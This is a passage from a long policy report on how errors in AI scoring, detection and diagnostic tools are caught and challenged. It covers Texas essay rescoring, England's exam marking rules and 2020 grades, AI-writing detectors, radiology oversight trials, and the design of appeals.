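Ordinary disagreement between human scorers, rather than machine error, could explain much of the 21%. In 2025, pairs of people independently scored about 14,500 short written answers from pupils in Massachusetts and Rhode Island on a scale from 0 to 3, and disagreed about 40% of the time. If the second score were higher in half of those cases, replacing the first score with the second would raise about 20% of scores. Texas uses different questions and scales, so the comparison is rough.

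People had also given the original score in 42% of the Texas cases where the score improved in 2026, although they score only about a quarter of responses. This does not prove that they are less accurate than the engine, because they get the responses that are hardest to score and the figures do not show how many human-scored tests the districts submitted.

The third-grade results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. In 2025, scores rose on 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests from Dallas, and in nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted across Texas. Rises of four points suggest a problem with some of the original scores, although careful selection by districts could explain the high rate of increases.

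A group of districts challenged computer scoring in court and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". This objection is sensible when the scores differ by one point but less convincing when the difference is large, and Texas itself treats the human score as better whenever it is higher than the machine's.

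The state points out that only a small share of all tests gained points. Pupils took more than three million reading tests in the 2024–25 school year, and about 6,200 scores, or 0.2%, had changed by late July. But nobody requested a rescore for most of the others, so this figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate. To find the true rate, Texas could have two people score each essay in a random sample of machine-scored essays, without seeing the machine's score, and count the changes in both directions.

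### Who gets a second reading

A corrected score can matter to a pupil even if the overall error rate is low. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of the 59 tests submitted for a second reading in 2025 received higher scores, and seven students moved from failing English to passing. News-Journal reports that some could then skip remedial classes and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. The students got a second reading because their district was willing to risk the $50 appeal fee. The principal thought few parents at the school, where most students come from low-income families, would take that risk.

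Texas has since made some rescoring automatic. Starting with the December 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency (2026) rescores essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level. According to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, a state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic human rescoring of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year. Families do not have to know about the procedure or pay for it.

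Automatic rescoring helps the students for whom one point matters most, who may not be the ones with the largest scoring errors. A pupil who lost six points, like the one in Lowell, could score well below the next level and get no second reading. It would therefore make sense for Texas to keep the appeals and also rescore essays whose scores differ greatly from those on the pupil's other work.

Texas can also correct many scores at once. The Texas Tribune reported in 2026 that about 27,200 students had gained credit after content experts reviewed brief typed answers and decided, for instance, that "ferst" could count as "first". The automated engine had not scored any of these answers, so the corrections don't show how accurate it is. But the state changed the scoring rule and applied it to everyone, so students did not need a district willing to appeal.

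### Why England keeps a human marker

Ofqual bans AI as the sole or primary marker in GCSEs and A levels. Williamson cites the need for human judgement and concerns about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Close agreement with human markers would not resolve these concerns, because an AI system might match their marks by rewarding long answers.

Generative AI, which includes the models behind chatbots, may give the same answer a different mark on another occasion, and the methods researchers use to explain its outputs can be misleading. Older engines that score measurable features of an essay give the same essay the same mark each time, and experts can work out why. Rhode Island's engine is closer to this older type because it measures about 850 features, such as spelling errors and sentence length. Some of Ofqual's concerns therefore apply less strongly to American essay scoring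 than to a chatbot marking A levels.

Williamson accepts that AI marking could be justified in the right conditions, but finds that current evidence does not support a general case for it. Each qualification would need evidence from its own questions and students. Ofqual is more supportive of using AI for quality assurance. For example, an examiner could mark the script first, and software could then flag marks that look wrong so that another examiner can check them. A human would still read the student's work, and the software's errors, including high-confidence ones, would not become the student's mark.

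Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that the current appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also said that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark.

Reviewing an AI system's mark would be harder in England than in Texas. English reviewers change a mark only if they find a marking error, not because they would have given a different mark themselves. An error can include a judgement that no reasonable marker would have made. If the first marker is an AI system that cannot reliably explain its mark, the reviewer has no reasoning to assess. Exam boards could instead have a person mark every challenged script afresh, but they would need enough trained examiners each summer. Williamson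 warns that AI marking could erode examiners' expertise because fewer people would practise marking.

### The grades of 2020

In 2020, England had to abandon exam grades calculated by a statistical model. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so schools sent the exam boards a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's model, which was a formula and not AI in the current sense, then adjusted the grades to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

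For larger groups of students, the model relied on the school's past results in the subject, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. This determined how many of each grade the school would get, and the grades were given to students in rank order. If the calculation gave a school no A* in physics, its best physics student could not get one. In very small groups, where past results were a poor guide, the model used the teachers' predictions. This tended to help independent schools, which often have smaller classes.

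When A level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted. Students could not appeal against their teachers' predictions or rankings. Only their school could appeal against the calculated grade, and only on limited grounds, such as wrong data or evidence that past results were a poor guide to that year's group. An excellent student at a school with weak past results could have a wrong grade even if all the data were correct.

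The government promised that students could also use their mock exam results as grounds for appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. Two days later, after protests and threats of legal action, it abandoned the calculated grades. Students received the grade their teachers had predicted, or the calculated grade if that was higher. This replaced hundreds of thousands of grades without reviewing each case, which was quicker than appeals and dealt with the cause of the complaints. Grades also rose well above those of previous years because teachers' predictions had been generous overall.

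Students would have struggled to rely on their right under data protection law to challenge automated decisions. Ofqual maintained that the model did not make such decisions, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. But the teachers could not override the calculated grades, and there were no exam scripts for anyone to read.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, has since set a higher standard. Its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics would let people learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and put their case to a staff member who can review and correct the decision. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education warns against giving up human accountability for high-stakes decisions. Neither document is binding, so a student cannot use either one to force a school to review a grade.

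### When a detector accuses a student

An AI-writing detector estimates whether software wrote a piece of text. When a university suspects plagiarism, it can compare the essay with the source, and the student can dispute the match. A detector provides only a score or a highlighted passage, with no original to compare, and the student often cannot find out why it flagged the work.

Even a low rate of false alarms can lead to many false accusations. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, of which 200 are largely AI-written. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 160 AI-written essays and 98 others, so about 38% of the flagged students would be innocent. If 2,000 of the essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 1,600 of them and 80 others, and only about 5% of the flagged students would be innocent. A university therefore cannot tell from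 the detector's false alarm rate alone how likely a flagged student is to be innocent.

Some students may also face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Detectors and writing tools have changed since then, but a university would need recent evidence on students like its own before relying on a lower figure.

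A university that accuses a student of misconduct normally has to show that the student more likely than not broke the rules. An AI detector can give staff a reason to ask questions, but other evidence is usually more informative. Staff can look at drafts and a document's editing history, check whether its sources exist, and ask the student to explain the argument. A missing draft proves little by itself, since honest students may not keep one.

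At the Australian Catholic University, some students felt they had to prove their innocence. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said the figures were substantially overstated. Staff asked some accused students for their notes and internet search histories. One nursing student waited about six months to be cleared, and her academic record showed "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs.

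The university said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including any case in which the detector's report was the only evidence. That share is not the detector's false alarm rate, because the referrals included other evidence and other kinds of misconduct. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025. Dismissing a case after months does not undo the harm to a student who needed the result to apply for a job. The university could have avoided some of that harm by requiring other evidence before opening a formal case.

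A dispute at Hingham High School in Massachusetts ended differently because the school had evidence beyond a detector score. Software flagged a student's history project as AI-generated, and his teacher checked its editing history. He had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours, and his notes cited books that did not exist. His parents sued, arguing that the school's rules had not clearly banned AI. In November 2024 a federal judge refused to order the school to change his grade while the case continued, finding that the school had good reason to conclude he had cheated.

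### When exam software flags a student

Exam-monitoring software checks students' identities and watches them through their webcams while they take tests at home. It may flag a student who looks away, talks or leaves the frame. These flags are weaker evidence of cheating than they may seem, because a student might look away to think, or talk because of a disability. A person should watch the recording before accusing the student, who should be able to see it and explain what happened.

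Students who have not been accused of anything may also object to how the software treats them. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that monitoring software had trouble detecting her face during exams in 2020, and that she had to shine a lamp on herself. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination. This shifted the burden of proof to the university, which had to show that the software had not disadvantaged her because of her skin colour.

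Pocornie could not have examined the software's code or the records of other students' exams, but the university could obtain evidence from the supplier. In October 2023 the institute concluded that the university had shown that the software had not discriminated against her. But it found that the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint, by not investigating carefully enough when she first raised it.

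## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

People appeal only the results they doubt, so hospitals and schools rely on overseers to find the other errors. In experiments, overseers catch some AI errors but miss many, and they also reverse some correct outputs. Oversight reduces total errors only if the corrections outnumber the wrong reversals, which becomes harder as AI gets more accurate.

### Too much trust and too little

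Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A radiologist may accept a false mark on a scan, or may overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it.

The opposite tendency is to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. A remedy for one tendency can worsen the other. If a hospital warns staff that the software makes mistakes, they may catch more mistakes but also override more good advice.

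### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

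Physicians given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both averages include the three cases on which neither group received faulty advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap on the faulty cases was about 23 points.

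In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because all participants had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the results do not show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

Wrong advice from a person can mislead doctors too. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors may therefore be no more likely to follow wrong advice from AI than from a person. But a fault in an AI system can affect more patients than a colleague's mistake usually does, because it can mislead every doctor who uses the system.

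If the problem is wrong advice in general, doctors may need warnings about particular cases more than they need more AI training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of the advice's accuracy on each case. Three AI models from different families produced the ratings.

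The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the size of the benefit is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is about half the loss in the earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. The physicians saw both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The models that produce the ratings may also share a mistake with ChatGPT, and a green light beside a wrong diagnosis could make a doctor more confident in it.

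### Does experience protect radiologists?

Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
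|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, though more experienced radiologists were misled less. The effect may be larger or smaller in a clinic, where the software errs far less often and patients depend on the result. Rarer errors could make radiologists less alert, but real consequences could make them more careful.

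Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as normal, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts. The AI's marks may also have been easier to check, because an expert can look at the marked spot and recognise a harmless widening of the vessel, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category does not point to anything in particular.

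Readers have even less to check when the software marks nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The group was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that some readers took a missing mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

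Bad AI advice can also change a patient's treatment even when the overseer reads the scan correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they still classified the image correctly, they changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI's estimate. A hospital that compared only the classifications would count these cases as successful oversight.

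### What happens in ordinary practice

Researchers cannot easily count overseers' mistakes in real hospitals, because the correct diagnosis is often unknown. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system as it introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second.

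Radiologists may have learned from experience that the software's flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Follow-up scans do not settle the question. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

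Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the software's flags and others rejected almost none. The researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected a moderate share of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Those who inspected few and those who inspected many each agreed with 81%. These last two groups would look alike in an override log, though presumably the first often ignored the software, while the second examined its findings closely and rejected some.

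*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that supports referrals to specialists. The trial found no sign that doctors simply copied the chatbot's assessments, since statistical tests could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors who worked without it. However, the trial included no planted errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

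### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI, a difference of 67 in every 1,000 cancers. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so using AI did not raise the rate of false alarms.

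Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were 12% less common in the AI group. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial was large enough to show that the AI arrangement was not substantially worse. The arrangement also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Sánchez. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

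Radiologists read the mammograms themselves rather than checking and approving AI diagnoses. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A score that was too low therefore removed only the second reading. If staff read only the images that the AI rated as risky, nobody would look at a mammogram with a cancer that the AI had missed.

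The trial shows that this combination can outperform two radiologists, but it does not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. The researchers did not compare the radiologists' decisions with the AI's outputs, which they would have needed to do to count those errors, and they did not test AI alone.

In another Swedish study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design kept the AI from biasing the first two readings, but the hospital still had to pay for both.

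### When overrides add more errors than they remove

Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and an overseer corrects 25 of them. The overseer also wrongly reverses 5% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds about 48 errors. The total rises from 50 to about 73, so patients would have been better off without the overseer. To avoid increasing the total, the overseer could wrongly reverse at most 25 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 2.6%.

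More generally, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the overseer reverses. The error rate after oversight is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*. Oversight reduces errors only if *r* is less than *ce*/(1 − *e*). The table shows this limit for an overseer who corrects half of the AI's errors.

| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the overseer corrects | Highest share of correct outputs the overseer can reverse without adding errors overall |
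|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 on average | 0.05% |

An overseer who wrongly reverses 2% of correct outputs would therefore improve the first two systems and worsen the last two. So a hospital that buys better software also needs better judgement from its overseers.

The limit is less strict if the AI's errors do more harm than the overseer's. If each missed cancer did as much harm as four unnecessary repeat scans, an overseer who caught 25 missed cancers could cause up to 100 unnecessary scans before the harm outweighed the benefit. If the AI gave 950 correct outputs, the overseer could therefore reverse up to 10.5% of them. Essay marking has no such imbalance, because a mark that is too low hurts the student equally whether a machine or a person gave it.

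Even a good doctor may find it hard to stay below the limit. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a clinician and an AI system each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. The clinician misdiagnoses 95 and the AI 75, including 15 whom both misdiagnose. Working alone, the clinician correctly diagnoses 60 of the 75 patients the AI gets wrong, so she looks like a promising overseer.

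But the clinician is also wrong about 80 patients whom the AI diagnosed correctly. If she replaced every diagnosis she disagreed with, she would make her own 95 errors, 20 more than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, she has to know when to overrule it. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a second clinician, who judges the case independently. At least 140 of the 1,000 patients would need this second opinion.

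They also want hospitals to measure how often staff and AI fail on the same cases before they buy a system. In the example, if the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about seven cases, so 15 shared errors suggest that the same cases are hard for both. But a hospital would need a very large audit to measure this precisely. Even staff and AI with independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could collect that many cases with known answers, so several would probably have to pool their data.

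### When AI is more accurate than its overseer

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that doctors who oversee AI may soon make care worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, concerns cognitive work such as diagnosing patients and choosing tests, not surgery or other physical procedures. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some of this work by 2030.

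Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments inside and outside medicine. When people were better than AI at a task, working together improved the results, but when AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. Part of the reason may be that highly trained experts are especially likely to distrust algorithms.

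The same meta-analysis can also support keeping people involved. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI did slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the better of the two alone, but clearly better (by 0.64) than people alone. The comparison with people alone matters most to a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors AI, while a hospital deciding whether to let AI work without a doctor needs the comparison with the better of the two.

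In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary reference materials, 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first, and 82% if they gave their own answer first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either combination of clinician and AI.

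An earlier trial with the same cases gave doctors the ordinary version of GPT-4. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% without it, while the AI alone scored 92%. How doctors and AI work together therefore seems to matter a great deal, but neither trial showed that doctors improved on the AI. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found much the same, though with only five cases. Physicians scored 29.0 points alone and 33.6 with AI, while AI alone scored 33.8.

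These trials also complicate the common advice that doctors should decide before they see the AI's answer. Amoei and colleagues recommend this so that doctors keep their independent judgement. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The researchers had not planted errors in the AI's advice, so following it usually helped. Clinicians who answered first also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital could avoid this problem by having the AI analyse the patient's data without seeing the doctor's answer.

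People can still improve AI output where AI is no better than they are. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care as more medically valid when a physician had revised an AI draft than when either had worked alone. There was no significant difference between the physicians' and the AI's unaided work in the main analysis.

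Critics also question what the essay's evidence measures. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* objects that many of the studies used simulated patients and tested tasks in isolation. In a Kenyan trial, AI support improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed. The trial did not test AI without doctors, so it cannot show whether AI or doctors would do better alone. It does show that better scores on written records may not make patients healthier. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Two of its authors also have a financial interest in the question. Vinod Khosla invests in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs a health AI company.

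John Whyte of the American Medical Association made a broader case for doctors in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is about people. Many patients agree, but doctors can comfort and talk with patients without having the power to overrule an accurate diagnosis. A hospital could keep doctors for those tasks and give AI more authority over other tasks.

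The overseer's job might then change from approving every output to handling cases that AI cannot. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can work, from least to most demanding. People can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect its individual errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A doctor might still take over reliably during a software failure even if she could no longer spot the system's rare mistakes.

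Software can also narrow the choices it leaves to a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people were more accurate when restricted to these answers, perhaps because the restriction prevented some of their worst reversals. However, it also prevents them from choosing the right answer when the set doesn't include it.

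### Loss of skill

Overseers may also get worse at the work they are supposed to check. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this. Researchers at four centres in Poland examined how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres began using AI in some colonoscopies, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

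The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the decline. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. But even a temporary decline would matter if the software broke down, because the hospital would have to rely on doctors who had become less vigilant.

AI can improve results while in use and still weaken this fallback. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that measured only assisted colonoscopies would see this improvement but miss any decline in how well doctors perform without AI. Sánchez therefore proposes studying whether regular tests of doctors without AI could serve as a safety check.

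Emanuel and his co-authors see doctors' loss of skill as a reason to expect AI's lead over doctors to grow. A hospital that still depends on doctors to correct its AI could instead treat this loss as a reason to have them work without the system some of the time. That would reduce accuracy in the unaided cases, at least where the AI helps, so practising on old scans may be safer.

### What graders did when asked to oversee

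Much less research has tested overseers in education. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to check an AI system's marks. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, which they found inefficient and often frustrating. Some felt that the AI had only given them extra work.

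Afterwards, they proposed checking only answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and answers that decided whether a student passed. Checking the zeros would have caught the Massachusetts essay that deserved a 6. Some participants also wanted to start with the answers the AI had scored with the least confidence, which would not have helped if the engine had given its zero with high confidence.

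The participants wanted to know the system's strengths and weaknesses, how it reached its marks, and exactly what they were responsible for. Two groups designed screens without a button to accept or reject each mark, so that graders would not go back to grading everything. The workshops explain why oversight is difficult, but the researchers did not measure how many errors the participants found.

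Graders may also be more willing to raise marks than to lower them. One participant who checked full marks felt bad about taking points away, and another thought that only marks that were too low hurt students. Marks that are too high, a common AI error, could therefore go uncorrected. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that an AI agent's total marks for handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with human marks but were 0.68 marks higher on average. The correlation shows that the AI put students in nearly the same order as the human grader, but it doesn't show that the marks were right. The AI's marks were higher even though the researchers had supplied detailed marking criteria, and they were higher again when the researchers repeated the grading a week later.

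The study recommends that instructors not rely on AI alone for students near a grade boundary, where two-thirds of a mark can change the result. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead advises instructors to accept the AI's full marks and concentrate on answers that are partly correct or ambiguous. That saves time if the full marks are reliable, as they were in the chemistry exam. But a generous system would give some undeserved full marks that nobody would check, so an instructor should first test a random sample of the full marks.

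### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems. For example, if a school's grading engine performs poorly, the school can justify keeping it by citing the teacher who reviews the marks, instead of fixing or abandoning it. The school can also blame the teacher when a wrong mark gets through.

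People's reactions to AI make this concern more plausible. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers, explains that people are more willing to accept AI when a human takes part, even if that person changes nothing important. Patients may assume the doctor has made the diagnosis more accurate or can explain it. In the rash experiment, respondents preferred visits with a clinician present, even though nobody had told them the clinician checked the AI's diagnosis.

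Green wanted institutions to provide evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. Sterz and colleagues accept much of his criticism but point to cases in which people did catch a machine's errors. They argue that oversight can reduce risks if the overseer has causal power, access to information, self-control and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). These four conditions are much like those in the EU data protection supervisor's paper.

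Someone checking an admissions tool may need only the power to disregard its recommendation, but a stop button that does not work gives an overseer no power. The overseer needs to understand the system only well enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Exhaustion can undermine the overseer's self-control, as can a task too dull for anyone to keep paying attention to.

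Sterz and colleagues consider the first three conditions sufficient to make a person morally responsible. This partly answers Green's worry about blame. If a hospital gives a radiologist too little time to look at the scans, she lacks what she needs to be responsible for the errors she misses, and the hospital should answer for them.

People may not be able to meet these conditions, however. The physicians in Pakistan could reject ChatGPT's advice and presumably wanted to make the right diagnosis, but many could not tell which advice was wrong. A hospital can give its staff more authority and time fairly easily, but it is much harder to give them the information they need to recognise the mistakes of a system that is usually better than they are. Case-by-case warnings may help, as they did in the second trial, but the doctors then depend on the AI models that produce the warnings.

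Green's demand for evidence is therefore compatible with the four conditions. A hospital could use the conditions to design the overseer's job, then test whether the overseer catches known errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not require such a test. Without one, a hospital has little basis for relying on an overseer to justify using a system it would otherwise consider too risky.

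## What makes a challenge to an AI output effective?

Because overseers miss many errors, the people affected need a way to get some of those errors corrected. A right to object works only if someone then reviews the result and corrects it when it is wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail. People may not learn the reasons for a decision, or may have no means of checking them. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it. The reviewers may follow no clear standard, or a successful challenge may change nothing. Each step depends on the one before, so a failure at any point ends the challenge.

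### The parts of a working challenge

The Massachusetts essay that scored 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6 would be a useful test case if the state created a formal appeal for pupils that young, who currently have none.

The family would first need notice that an engine had scored the essay and that they could object. Otherwise they might assume a trained reader had chosen the zero and never file an appeal. Abiri wants this notice in plain language, along with clear rules on who can appeal, a simple form and support for those who need it.

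The family also needs to know what counts as grounds for a challenge. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A zero for a child who normally writes well should be enough to trigger a review. If the state first required proof of a scoring error, the family would need evidence that only a rereading could provide. The reviewer also needs a published standard for changing a score, or two families with the same complaint could get different answers.

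To argue their case, the family needs to see the essay, the marking criteria and the points awarded for each criterion. Without the essay, which the state will stop releasing for younger pupils in 2027, they could not point to passages that support their case.

The reviewer should be able to change the score, should not have been responsible for the original one, and should reread the essay without knowing it received a zero. A reviewer who knows about the zero may look for reasons to justify it, much as wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists. A contractor that reviews its own scoring engine also has a reason to find few faults. Abiri suggests an appeal unit separate from the original decision-makers, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

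An otherwise good procedure can fail because of its deadlines. The filing period should start when the family can see the score. In Massachusetts in 2026, the schools' reporting window closed before families could see the scores. The reviewer needs a deadline too. A correction in spring does little for a pupil who has already spent the autumn in a remedial class, and a patient who doubts a scan reported as clear may need an answer within days.

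If a pupil successfully appeals an AI-generated score, the school should correct the consequences as well as the score. For example, if a mistaken zero put the pupil in a remedial class, the school should also move the pupil out of that class.

Finally, someone has to look for other people affected by the same fault. An appeals office that corrected only this essay would have left the rest of the roughly 1,400 wrong scores uncorrected.

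### Why an explanation may not supply grounds

An explanation of how a system reached a result may not give a person any reason to think the result is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes this precise by defining two kinds of wrong decision. Suppose software accuses a student of cheating whenever it estimates that the probability of cheating is above a threshold *τ*, such as 90%.

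- The accusation is *normatively contestable* if it does not match the truth, because the student did not cheat.
- It is *epistemically contestable* if the evidence does not justify it. The software's estimate is above *τ*, but the true probability, given correct information about the student's work, is not.

An accusation against an honest student whose work looks very suspicious could be normatively contestable but not epistemically contestable. It would be wrong even though the software had made the best use of the available evidence.

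A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, a school might tell a pupil that a failed essay would have passed with 40 more words. If 40 words of padding should make no difference, the scoring engine has graded one version wrongly, but the explanation does not show whether the shorter essay should have passed or the longer one should have failed.

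Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a person's case and a very similar one deserve the same decision but receive different ones, the model makes an error near the person's case, though not necessarily in it. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence for overturning a particular decision. Similar cases can also deserve different decisions, as when a bank lends to an 18-year-old but refuses an otherwise identical 17-year-old.

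Explanations that estimate each feature's influence have a similar limit. If one showed that better spelling lowered the score, the engine would clearly be faulty, but the pupil's mark might still be right.

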